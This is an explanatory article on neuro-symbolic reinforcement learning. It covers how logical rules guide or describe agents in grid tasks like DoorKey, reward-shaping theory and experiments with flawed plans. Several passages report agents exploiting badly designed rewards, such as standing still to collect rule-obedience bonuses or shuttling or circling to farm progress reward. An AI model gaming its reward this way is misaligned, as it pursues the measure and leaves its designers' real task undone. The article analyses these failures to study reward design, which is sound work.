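# Checking reinforcement learning agents by reading their symbolic rules

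## Rules given to an agent and rules learned by it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a warehouse or a simulated road, and receives numerical rewards that depend on the results. Most current agents store what they have learned in a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers that nobody can read as a plan. Some researchers therefore use logic, either supplying if-then rules to steer the training or building agents whose learned behaviour takes the form of such rules. They usually count readability among the benefits. Whether someone can tell from reading the rules that the agent will behave properly depends a good deal on which rules they are reading.

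### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent is in a *state*, which describes its situation, and takes an *action*. The environment then passes to a new state and issues a *reward*, often zero. The mapping from situations to actions that the agent follows is its *policy*; many policies give each action a probability and leave the rest to chance. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim of training as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Many algorithms also count late rewards for less than early ones, and the quantity they try to increase is the *return*:

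Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead adds about 0.37 to the return.

An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest would learn little about the others, so training has to mix *exploitation*, using what the agent has learned, with *exploration*, trying other actions. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the top-rated action otherwise. Designers usually start with a high ε and reduce it during training.

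### The DoorKey task

DoorKey is a small grid puzzle that researchers in this area often use as a test. According to its official documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. Five actions have an effect: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. The agent sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares, each encoded as three numbers for the object's type, colour and condition (a door can be open, closed or locked). If the agent reaches the goal, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed); otherwise it receives zero. With 640 steps allowed, the reward is 0.91 for finishing in 64 steps and 0.1 for finishing on the last step.

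*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the pick-up action has an effect only in the very few states where the agent stands correctly in front of the key, and that opening the door works in exactly one state. An agent that moves at random will mostly run out of time with a reward of zero. It cannot learn from a long string of zeros, which is why giving it a hint is appealing.

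The official puzzle has a single key. *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra and De Raedt, 2023) scattered keys of several colours around the room, and the agent needs the one that matches the door. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) used grids with up to four keys. With more than one key, the agent can choose the wrong one, so a rule about keys can be right or wrong.

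### Reading a rule

Here is the rule for picking up a key:

`pickup(X) ← key(X), sameColor(X,Y), door(Y), notCarrying`

The arrow means "if" and each comma means "and". X and Y are variables that can stand for any object in the grid. The four items to the right of the arrow are *predicates*, named statements about the situation that are either true or false: key(X) is true when X is a key, door(Y) when Y is a door, sameColor(X,Y) when the two have the same colour, and notCarrying when the agent's hand is empty. The right-hand side is called the body of the rule and the left-hand side its head. Under this rule, the agent should pick up X if X is a key, there is a door of the same colour, and the agent is not already holding something.

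Suppose the grid contains a red key, a blue key and a blue door. Put the red key in place of X and the door in place of Y, and sameColor comes out false, so the rule yields nothing. With the blue key in place of X all four conditions hold, and the conclusion is to pick up the blue key. Since the rule mentions no particular colour, it works just as well for a green door and ten keys. Two more rules complete the set:

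`toggle(X) ← door(X), locked(X), carryingKey(Z), sameColor(X,Z)`

`goto(X) ← goal(X), unlocked`

That is, unlock a locked door when you hold a key of its colour, and head for the goal once the way is open.

The predicate key(X) still needs a *grounding*, a procedure that determines from the agent's numerical input whether the predicate is true of a given object. In DoorKey, this procedure is a code lookup, because the environment provides each object's type and colour directly. A robot with a camera receives no such codes, so its designers generally have to train a network to ground the predicate. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning this mapping from raw data to symbols as a key challenge for combining neural networks with symbolic knowledge.

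The head of the rule also needs translating, and the same printed rule can produce quite different behaviours depending on how this is done. In Hazra and De Raedt's version, picking up a key is a high-level action in which the agent drops any key it already holds, walks to the new one and takes it. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) reuses the rule, but its agent's pick-up action is the single basic move. If the grounding makes key(X) true of every key in view, the rule will call for that move even from across the room, where it does nothing.

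### Three ways to get it wrong

Under an *incorrect* rule, the agent gets advice to pick up the wrong key. For example, if the rule has "not" in front of sameColor(X,Y), the agent at the blue door gets advice to pick up the red key.

A *vague* rule accepts any key:

`pickup(X) ← key(X), notCarrying`

*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf and Musolesi, 2023) gives, as an illustration, a rule that the agent should pick up a key in front of it with probability 1. This is good advice in a grid with one key. If somebody adds a second key, the rule becomes vague because it applies to every key, not only the right one. A reviewer who has only seen the one-key puzzle will find nothing wrong with it.

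An *incomplete* rule set might have a sound pickup rule but no rule for toggling the door, so an agent standing in front of the locked door with the right key gets no advice. Murari and colleagues openly use incomplete rules. In one of their tasks, the agent must bring both coffee and mail to an office, but the rules cover only the coffee.

A rule that omits a condition is not necessarily flawed. Veronese and colleagues print the pickup rule twice in their paper, once with notCarrying and once without. Whether the difference matters depends on what happens when an agent already carrying a key tries to pick up another, which the rule alone doesn't show.

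### Guiding, learned and extracted rules

A line of logic can stand in three different relations to an agent, and its wording does not reveal which.

A *guiding rule* steers training. People write it or take it from earlier work. Reading it shows what the designers wanted the agent to try, but the finished agent may behave differently. Murari and colleagues gradually reduce the influence of their rules to zero during training so that the agent can learn to depart from bad ones, and the result is an ordinary neural policy.

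A *learned rule* is produced by training and is part of the policy the agent runs, so anyone reading the rule is reading a working part of the agent. Hazra and De Raedt train a small network that assigns each possible condition a probability of belonging in the body of an action's rule. Training raises the probability of conditions that lead to reward and lowers that of the rest, and the resulting rules set the probability of each action. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains symbolic policies directly, then compares the learned rules with a reference set from an outside source.

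An *extracted rule* is a description fitted to an existing neural policy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) take examples of an agent's choices and search for rules that explain them, using predicates defined by people. The agent never consults these rules, so they can describe it wrongly. The paper therefore proposes the activation rate as a measure of how well the rules match the agent's behaviour.

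Hazra and De Raedt's agent learned the DoorKey rule. Three years later, Murari and colleagues used it to guide other agents, as did Veronese, Farinelli and Meli. Someone who found the rule in a project's files would have to ask whether the agent had learned it or been given it.

### Where guidance enters training

Designers can build a guiding rule into the reward by giving the agent a bonus when it follows the rule. Murari and colleagues built their comparison agents this way. They also gave those agents extra reward for progress through a *reward machine*, a small diagram of the task's stages with rewards attached to the steps between them.

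Rules can also influence the agent's choice of actions without changing the reward. When the agent explores by choosing an action at random, the algorithm raises the probability of the actions the rules recommend. Veronese, Farinelli and Meli control the size of this increase with a confidence setting, which they set to 0.8. If the rules recommend one of five actions, the agent then has a 50% chance of choosing it when exploring.

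Rules can also be part of the *loss*, the number that training reduces by adjusting the network. *SymDQN* (2025) uses a fuzzy logic, in which a formula can be partly true, so that the loss can include logical formulas and training moves the network towards satisfying them.

All of these are *soft guidance*, which makes some actions likelier or better rewarded but leaves every action possible. A *hard constraint* forbids or forces actions. Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, tested a strict version on a maze from the same family as DoorKey. Their agent chose only how to move, and the rules triggered every pick-up, drop and toggle as soon as the conditions held, both in training and afterwards. With correct hand-written rules, the success rate rose from 88.8 to 98.2 per cent. It was 90.0 per cent with a milder method, which borrows from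 an older safety technique called *shielding*: the agent trained without the rules, which then overrode its choices at run time.

The strict version depends on its rules being correct. With the incorrect DoorKey rule, the agent could never pick up the matching key, however long it trained. Under soft guidance, it would still have some chance of picking it up.

It is not always clear from a rule itself whether it is soft or hard. Murari and colleagues note that one of their methods would become shielding if its confidence setting were raised to 1. Conversely, a rule that looks like a prohibition can be soft. Wolf and Musolesi have a rule that sets the probability of moving forward to zero when there is lava ahead, but they average the probabilities when several rules apply at once. A second rule that set "forward" to 1 would therefore raise the agent's chance of walking into the lava to a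 half, based on the rules alone.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking whether a system meets its specification (a formal statement of which behaviours it may show), from *validation*, which is checking whether the specification, or the system, does what people want. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) take this distinction from the software standards of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, in *STL*, a study of specifications written in temporal logic (a formal language for describing the order and timing of events).

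An agent trained on the vague specification "the agent is carrying a key within 100 steps" might meet it on every grid tested, and a computer might even prove that it always will. The agent could still end up at a blue door with a red key, in which case verification would have succeeded on a useless specification. Hurley and colleagues point out that one unwanted behaviour that a specification permits is enough to show that it is invalid. Showing that it is valid takes much more work, because the checker has to rule out every such behaviour. They also quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors". If she is roughly right, validation deserves most of the attention, and it is what people are usually attempting when they read an agent's rules.

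### What has to hold before reading is enough

Reading the rules can establish that an agent behaves well only if four things are all true.

1. **The rules are what the agent runs.** Guiding rules fail here as soon as their influence has faded. Oswald and colleagues also trained a network to imitate their rules and then ran the agent without them, and they warn that such a learned copy can drift from the original. Even learned rules may govern behaviour only loosely. In a worked example from Hazra and De Raedt, the action whose rule is satisfied gets a probability of 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for an action whose rule is not.

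2. **The predicates mean what they say.** Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car that learns to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Either one leads to the same decision, so the car can learn a "red light" predicate that also comes out true for pedestrians, and still drive correctly throughout training. Then somebody adds a rule that lets it proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is in the road. The new rule reads well, and the car may drive at a person.

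3. **The rules together have the right consequences in the environment.** In the maze that Oswald and colleagues used, the agent has to unlock a door with a key and then pick up a ball, for which it needs a free hand. Imagine an agent that acts only on its rules, with a good rule for the key, a good rule for the door and a good rule for the ball, but none for putting the key down. It would open the door, walk up to the ball and get stuck. A reader who went through the rules one at a time would find no mistake.

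4. **The reader can work those consequences out.** With three DoorKey rules and a picture of the grid, most people probably can. It gets difficult sooner than one might expect: when Hurley and colleagues asked people whether formal specifications for a simple grid game would always lead to a win, the answers were right 65 per cent of the time, and guessing would have scored 50.

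## What theory says about wrong and vague guidance

A flawed guiding rule can slow the agent's learning but still let it eventually find the best policy, or it can change which policy scores best, so that more training reinforces the wrong behavior. Which of these happens depends mostly on where in training the rule is applied, and for several common methods a short calculation is enough to determine it.

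### Extra rewards that cancel out

Suppose the designers turn their advice into a score for each state, called a *potential* and written Φ(s), which is higher the closer they think the state is to success. Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, did this for DoorKey: carrying a key adds 0.5 to the potential, for instance, and having an open door in view adds 1. *Potential-based reward shaping* then adds the following to the ordinary reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

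F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it reaches a state with a higher potential and pays when it goes back. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. The agent cannot influence the first, Φ(s₀), because it has not acted yet. If the last is zero, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this for any potential, sensible or not, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, rescaling the rewards is the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

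In the earlier grid with the blue door, the blue key and the red key, a vague potential might give 0.5 for carrying any key. At γ = 0.99, the agent gets 0.495 for picking up the red key, then loses 0.005 on each step it keeps holding the key and 0.5 when the episode ends. Discounted back to the pick-up, these losses total exactly 0.495, so the agent gains nothing overall from the potential by picking up the red key.

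Potential-based shaping can make an agent prefer a worse outcome if end states keep a nonzero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With those potentials, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for the good ending and 1,000γ for the bad one, so it prefers the bad one whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes the problem.

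*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) also requires the potential to be zero when an episode reaches its time limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) leaves the potential as it is at a time limit and gives a bound on the resulting error. With 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the error is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential.

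Syed also worries that a potential computed from a DoorKey agent's partial view of the grid might change the optimal policy. This seems overcautious because, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out, the terms cancel along every path, so the guarantee carries over to agents with a limited view.

### Bonuses for obeying a rule

If the designers reward the agent each time it obeys a rule, as Murari and colleagues did with their comparison agents, the bonuses don't cancel out. Suppose the rule recommends "pick up" whenever a key is in view, even from across the room, and the agent receives 0.01 each time it obeys. An agent that stands still and keeps trying to pick up the distant key collects a discounted total of about 1.0 over 640 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 64 steps receives about 0.48 for doing so. Even if it also received the bonus on all 64 steps, which is impossible, its total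 would be about 0.96. The best policy under these rewards is therefore to stand still and keep trying to pick up the key, and longer training will only bring the agent closer to that policy.

Rewarding progress has the same defect if the agent is not penalized for going back. In a navigation example from Khabibullaev and Dandekar, an agent that shuttles between two neighbouring squares earns 0.118 per round trip of six actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, repeating this forever is worth 0.118 ÷ (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is roughly what the agent could earn by reaching the goal. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of this type, including a simulated cyclist that could ride in circles collecting its reward, to bonuses that were not potential-based.

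A one-time bonus rules out the loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which course of events the agent prefers. In the DoorKey example, a five-step detour lowers the return by about 0.03, so a single early bonus of 0.05 for visiting some irrelevant square would make the detour permanently worthwhile.

Since Murari and colleagues used plain bonuses, the results of their comparison agents are weak evidence about potential-based shaping.

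### What a bad potential costs

The guarantee covers the end result of learning but not its speed. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by drawing exploration away from the useful part of the environment. In the red-key example, the agent gets its 0.495 at once and loses most of it much later. Until it has learned about the later loss, the red key looks like a good choice.

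Many agents keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. Müller and Kudenko cite a proof by Wiewiora that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to adding the potential to the initial Q-values. A wrong potential therefore only delays learning, because it gives the agent wrong first estimates that experience has to overwrite. Syed writes that shaping from incorrect knowledge can at worst be uninformative, which is right about the optimal policy but understates how long the agent can take to reach it.

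Even perfect advice may not help. Müller and Kudenko tried the ideal potential, which is the true best return from each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 still had not settled after 100,000 training steps.

The zero potential at the end of an episode also has a side effect when the other potentials are negative. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to −1 at the start and let it rise towards zero at the goal. Stepping into lava ends the episode, so the potential jumps to zero there too. Halfway along the route, an agent gets about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal (using straight-line distance). Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards for dying and for succeeding are equal, so lava is never the best choice. But an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet, and their agent died in lava more than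 twice as often during this period.

### Relying on a guess about the future

Some methods give up the guarantee in exchange for speed. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a *heuristic* h(s), a guess at the best return available from state s. They choose a mixing number λ between 0 and 1 and train the agent on a changed reward and a smaller discount factor:

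new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)  new discount factor = λγ

(If chance affects the next state, h(s′) is an average over the possibilities.) At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent considers only its next step and relies on the guess for everything after that. A lower λ makes the problem easier to learn because the agent has to work out less of the future itself.

Their main theorem splits the agent's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts, *regret* and *bias*. Regret comes from not fully solving the changed task, and further training can reduce it. Bias comes from training on the changed task at all, and further training will not remove it while λ stays below 1.

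The bias is zero if the heuristic is exactly right. A constant error also does no harm, because adding the same number to every state's value leaves the comparison between states as it was. If the remaining error is at most e in any state, the bias is at most

((1 − λγ) ÷ (1 − γ))² × e

At γ = 0.99 this comes to about 35e for λ = 0.95 and about 2,550e for λ = 0.5. These are worst cases, and the formula is loose, since it allows a bias of e at λ = 1, where the true bias is zero.

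A second bound in the paper, which is more informative about rules, attributes the bias to a heuristic that is too low along the optimal path or too high in the states the agent visits. A heuristic that rates the red key above the blue one at a blue door makes both errors, while one that rates every key as highly as the right one makes only the second error.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a row of ten squares, where the best policy is always to move right. They use the values of a short-sighted policy as a bad heuristic. With it, the agent learns the wrong policy at λ = 0.5, but is certain to find the right one as λ approaches 1. The values of a purely random policy are a much better heuristic. Although the random policy earns even less from the starting square, its values work better because they rise and fall along the row in the same way as the true values. The full method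 raises λ during training, so the heuristic's bias fades.

Veronese and colleagues and Murari and colleagues cite this paper when they say that reward-based guidance is sensitive to inaccurate heuristics. The bias theorem supports this claim only when the discount factor is also reduced. Cheng and colleagues say that potential-based shaping with the original discount factor preserves the ordering of policies, but that it doesn't necessarily speed up learning. In their robot simulations, it made learning worse.

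### How long the agent can search for the next subgoal

Guidance often takes the form of a plan, such as "get the key, open the door, reach the goal". In the usual scheme, each completed step raises the potential by the same amount. Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023) found in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* that this scheme has a weakness even when the plan is correct.

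Say the agent has just reached a subgoal, raising its potential from Φ_old to Φ_new. It receives γΦ_new − Φ_old. On each later step without further progress it receives (γ − 1)Φ_new, a small loss. After n such steps the discounted total is

γΦ_new − Φ_old + (γ − 1)Φ_new(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)

The sum in the last bracket equals γ(1 − γⁿ) ÷ (1 − γ), so the whole expression simplifies to γⁿ⁺¹Φ_new − Φ_old. This reaches zero when γⁿ⁺¹ = Φ_old ÷ Φ_new, or

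n = log_γ(Φ_old ÷ Φ_new) − 1

If the agent needs more than n steps to find the next subgoal, its early experience will make reaching the last one look like a mistake. At γ = 0.99, the agent has about 68 steps when going from subgoal 1 to subgoal 2 (a ratio of 1/2), and about 8 when going from subgoal 10 to subgoal 11 (a ratio of 10/11). At the hundredth subgoal it has none, and after that it loses reward at the moment it makes progress.

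Unnecessary steps in a plan can therefore harm learning. Adding ten pointless subgoals to the start of a good plan turns the move from the first real subgoal to the second into the move from subgoal 11 to 12, and the agent's allowance drops from 68 steps to about 8. Müller and colleagues tested a plan padded this way, and the agent with the linear potential never succeeded, even though the padding did not change the optimal policy.

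Their remedy is a potential that multiplies by a fixed base b at every subgoal. The ratio is then always 1/b, and with b = 32 the agent gets about 344 steps for each subgoal. The drawback is that early subgoals are worth very little. The potential at the final subgoal equals the goal reward, so in a plan with six subgoals the first is worth about 0.00000003 of that reward. The agents in this study stored their values in a table, which can represent such small differences, but a neural network might well fail to.

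### Biasing the choice of action

In SR-DQN, the method of Veronese and colleagues, the confidence setting ρ determines how strongly the rules affect exploration. Each suggested action gets weight ρ, every other action gets weight 1 − ρ, and the algorithm divides the weights by their sum to get probabilities.

With five actions and a single, wrong suggestion, the agent picks the right action with probability (1 − ρ) ÷ (ρ + 4(1 − ρ)). One unlucky choice does little harm, but tasks like DoorKey need several right choices in sequence. The probabilities of making three right choices in a row, with the same quality of advice each time, are as follows.

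| Advice | Chance of the right action | Average attempts to get three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 125 |
| Right, ρ = 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Wrong, ρ = 0.8 | 0.125 | 512 |
| Right, ρ = 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.1 |
| Wrong, ρ = 0.99 | 0.0097 | about 1.1 million |

Raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.99 helps the designers little if their advice is right, and makes the search far longer if it is wrong. Suppose they think the advice is either right for all three choices or wrong for all three. At ρ = 0.8, the advice shortens the expected search if the chance that it is right exceeds about 77 per cent. At ρ = 0.99, that chance must exceed about 99.99 per cent. In theory, a wait of a million attempts is only a delay, but in practice the training budget may run out first.

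Vague advice is much safer than wrong advice. If a rule suggests all five actions, each has a probability of 0.2, as if the rule did not exist. If it suggests two actions and one is right, the right one has a probability of 0.36 at ρ = 0.8, which is lower than the 0.5 from a precise rule but higher than the 0.2 without a rule.

Values of ρ below 0.5 make the agent avoid what the rules suggest. Veronese and colleagues describe settings of 0.5 and lower as giving the rules too little influence, but by their formula a setting of 0.2 would reverse the advice.

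### Rescaled Q-values

SR-DQN also uses the weights when the agent is exploiting what it has learned. It multiplies each Q-value by 1 + εw, where w is the action's weight and ε is the current exploration rate, and takes the action with the highest result. With five actions, one suggestion and ρ = 0.8, the normalised weights are 0.5 for the suggested action and 0.125 for each of the others.

The multiplication has the intended effect only when Q-values are positive. If ε = 1 and two actions both have a value of 0.6, the suggested action's value rises to 0.9 and the other's to 0.675, so the agent prefers the suggested one. If both values are −10, the suggested action's value falls to −15 and the other's to −11.25, so the agent prefers the other action even when the rule is correct. At a value of zero, the rule has no effect.

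The tasks in the paper mostly avoid this problem. Rewards in DoorKey and OfficeWorld are never negative (an OfficeWorld agent that steps on a decoration fails and gets zero reward), so the true values cannot be negative either. An untrained network could still produce some negative estimates early on. The problem would occur constantly in tasks with a penalty for every step, which are common.

Positive values cause a subtler problem. In DoorKey, ε falls from 1 to 0.3 during the first 30 per cent of training and stays there. At ε = 0.3 the factors are 1.15 and 1.04, so an exploiting agent chooses a suggested action even if its value is almost 10 per cent below the best. A move that does nothing wastes one step and has about 99 per cent of the best value. If a faulty rule kept suggesting such a move, the agent would repeat it whenever it was exploiting and would break away only on exploratory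 steps, about one step in seven. This could happen even if its Q-values were perfectly accurate. To remove the effect, the designers would have to lower ε to about 0.03 or switch off the rescaling after training.

### Two methods for agents that learn probabilities directly

Murari and colleagues adapted the idea to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm whose network outputs action probabilities directly. After each batch of experience, PPO makes actions that did better than expected more likely and actions that did worse less likely, with a limit that discourages large changes.

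Their first method, H-PPO-Product, multiplies the network's probability for each suggested action by 1 + λε and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. λ is the designers' confidence in the rules and is at most 1, while ε starts at no more than 1 and falls during training. The factor is therefore at most 2, so the rules can at most double the odds of taking a suggested action over an unsuggested one. If the network gives five actions 0.2 each and the rule is wrong, the right action still has a probability of at least 0.167, and three right choices in a row take at most 216 attempts on average. The advice also has less effect once the network gives one action most of the probability. A suggested action with a probability of 0.01 rises only to about 0.02. If the rules suggest every action, the factor cancels out.

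The second method, H-PPO-SymLoss, adds a term to the loss. It first builds a reference policy from the rules in the same way as SR-DQN, with a confidence η in place of ρ. It then adds a second copy of PPO's objective, weighted by Θ, which compares the network with this reference policy instead of with its previous version.

The agent's own experience determines whether the added term raises or lowers an action's probability, and the rules affect only how far. With η = 0.8 and one suggested action out of five, the reference probability is 0.5 for the suggested action and 0.125 for each of the others. Under the usual PPO limit of 20 per cent, the added term stops raising the probability of a successful action at 0.6 if the rules suggest it and at 0.15 if they do not. It stops lowering the probability of an unsuccessful action at 0.4 or 0.1, respectively. If the rule is wrong, the right action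 loses the extra support above 0.15, but the ordinary PPO objective can keep raising its probability.

### Fading guidance and hard constraints

Murari and colleagues fade the rules out by reducing ε and Θ to zero, but this removes only the rules' direct influence. The indirect influence can last longer because a PPO agent learns from the actions it takes. If early guidance has left the right action with a tiny probability, the agent may hardly ever try it again. Neither Murari and colleagues nor Veronese and colleagues prove that their agents recover from bad rules. They argue informally that the network gradually takes over.

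Some related methods have stronger guarantees. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a potential can change during training and still leave the optimal policy unchanged. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed the same guarantee for a method that learned a changing potential from arbitrary advice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method could change the optimal policy, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit. The alternative from Behboudian and colleagues applies the advice when the agent chooses actions and gradually reduces its influence to zero. Under the conditions they state, the agent converges to an optimal policy even if the advice is misleading.

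All of this depends on the agent still being able to try actions the rules don't suggest. At ρ = 1, SR-DQN would give every unsuggested action a weight of zero and never explore it, so Veronese and colleagues require ρ to be below 1. In H-PPO-SymLoss, η = 1 would make the reference probability of these actions zero. H-PPO-Product does not rule them out even at λ = 1, because the factor is only 2.

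Syed proves that a wrong hard constraint can rule out every optimal policy. Suppose every optimal policy passes through a certain state and has to take a certain action there, and the constraint forbids that action. Every policy that obeys the constraint skips the necessary action, so the best policy the agent can still follow earns strictly less than an optimal one. More training cannot help, because the agent never sees what the forbidden action would have led to and so never collects evidence that the rule is wrong. With the incorrect DoorKey rule as a hard constraint, the best achievable return is zero.

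Incomplete knowledge can block an action the agent needs as easily as false knowledge can. Syed's constraint blocks a pick-up if the agent's knowledge base lists some things that can be picked up but not the object in front of the agent. If the knowledge base has no information about pick-ups, the constraint blocks none. Adding only the true fact that balls can be picked up then prevents the agent from picking up the key. A hard constraint that is too loose does not cause this problem. For example, one that forbids picking up anything except keys still lets the agent take the red key or the blue one, though the agent must learn for itself which of them opens the door.

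## Training experiments with flawed rules

In potential-based shaping, even a very bad potential can only delay learning, and the designers of methods that fade out their rules hope the same is true of flawed rules. Experiments are needed to find out how long the delay lasts and whether the agent overcomes it before training ends. Researchers have studied this since at least 2008, mostly by giving an agent in a small game a plan or a set of rules with a known fault.

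### A missing door and imaginary flags

The early experiments used a maze of 13 by 18 squares, divided into rooms and halls, with six flags. The agent earns a reward for each flag it brings to the goal. The episode ends when it reaches the goal, so an agent that takes one nearby flag straight there earns a quick reward and may never learn about the rest. In *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Grześ and Kudenko tested SARSA, a simple algorithm that updates a table of Q-values after every step, on this maze. In ten runs without guidance, SARSA never learned to bring more than one flag. With a correct plan, turned into a potential that rose by 1 at each completed step of the plan, it collected all six in some runs.

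Grześ and Kudenko then tried four faulty plans. The first omitted a door between two rooms and sent the agent on a longer route. This did no harm, because the agent found the door anyway. Going through it earned a larger shaping reward than usual, since the room behind it came three steps later in the plan. The second plan relied on a door that did not exist, which they call "destructive" for SARSA. The third left out one of the flags, and the fourth had the agent collect them in a wasteful order. With the last two, SARSA never did better than the plan itself.

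DynaQ, an algorithm that also builds a model of the maze from experience and practises in it between moves, did much better. Even with the non-existent door in its plan, a mistake that could ruin another learner's results, it came close to the best possible result and did better than with no plan. It was also the only learner to find the omitted flag. It improved on the wasteful order too, but only when the potential also counted the flags collected so far.

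*Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) cites this study for the claim that a flawed plan can be worse than no plan. The study itself is less definite. Its summary states that agents did best with plan-based shaping even when the plan contained errors, though the baseline, an unguided SARSA agent that brings back a single flag, is not hard to beat.

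Efthymiadis and colleagues let the agent correct the plan. Suppose the only flag is in room A, but the plan also sends the agent to room C for a flag that isn't there. For each flag, the agent tracks the ratio of times it has found the flag to times it has failed to. If this ratio drops below 0.3, then the next time the agent enters the room, it stops learning and searches the room by trying every action in every square. If it doesn't find the flag, it deletes the flag from its knowledge, and a planner computes a new plan. The checks begin only after a few hundred episodes, because early in training the agent also fails to find real flags.

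In the same maze, when the plan included one, two or three imaginary flags, an agent without this procedure performed below the optimum for all 50,000 episodes. An agent with it performed poorly for a few hundred episodes, then matched a correctly informed agent. Results were similar with up to eight imaginary flags. The reward shaping used does not change which policy is best, so the agents without the procedure would presumably have reached the optimum eventually, but 50,000 episodes is a lot for a maze of this size.

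The search relies on jumping back to earlier positions at will, which only a simulated agent can do. The version in this paper can remove false facts but can't add missing ones. Efthymiadis and colleagues also didn't include an agent without a plan in their comparison, so their experiment doesn't show whether the uncorrected plan was worse than having no plan.

### Four plans from an ill-informed expert

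Müller and colleagues imagined a human expert who gets something wrong in each of four tasks. They gave the resulting plans to agents with the linear potential, to agents with the team's exponential potential, and to ASGRL, a method that Guan and colleagues published in 2022. ASGRL trains separate policies for the stages of a plan and learns several ways of completing each stage (three in these experiments), in case the first does not lead to the goal. The baseline was ordinary Q-learning with no plan. Every method had 500,000 training steps and ten runs.

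In the Mario task, the agent needs two keys to open a door upstairs. Both keys are downstairs, and a box hides one of them. A tube leads down but not up, and the ladder breaks after one use. The expert doesn't know about the tube or the hidden key. An agent that followed the expert's plan exactly would climb down the ladder, break it, and be stuck below with one key. All four methods still succeeded, including the one without a plan, because the task is small enough to solve by chance. Guan and colleagues had found that plain Q-learning did much worse here. Müller and colleagues got the better result by reducing exploration and the learning rate only after successes, as ASGRL does, so part of the apparent benefit of guidance had come from a badly tuned baseline.

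The Household experiment tests a vague plan. A robot must take a green key to a green door, take a blue key to a blue door, recharge, and reach the goal. An orange key opens nothing. The expert knows the steps and their order but cannot tell the keys apart, so the plan accepts any key. Without a plan, only 40 per cent of runs solved the task reliably by the end of training. With the vague plan, agents using either kind of potential solved it reliably, and those using the exponential one did so sooner. An instruction to get any key is therefore still useful, since the agent can learn by trial which key opens the door. It is unknown how much the vagueness hurt performance, because no agent received a plan that named the right keys.

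The over-planned version uses the same padded plan that the linear potential never succeeded with. Its ten useless steps lead the robot around the first room and leave it in front of the orange key. ASGRL learned the task a little more slowly than before. Its agents don't learn to skip the useless steps, because the method favours completing as many subgoals as possible, and the success rate doesn't reflect this.

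In the Minecraft task, the agent works up from a wooden pickaxe to shears, which it can use to harvest grass. It can carry only one item of each kind, but the expert doesn't know this and tells it to start by collecting four pieces of wood, then make three planks and two sticks. ASGRL needs a plan that works for at least one route to the goal, which this one does not. The exponential potential let the agent skip the impossible steps and resume at the later ones.

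| Task | What the expert got wrong | No plan | ASGRL | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Tube and hidden key missing | Reliable within 250,000 steps | Usually slightly better than no plan | Usually slightly better than no plan | Usually slightly better than no plan |
| Household | Any key accepted | 40% of runs reliable | More reliable than no plan | Reliable by the end | Reliable, and sooner |
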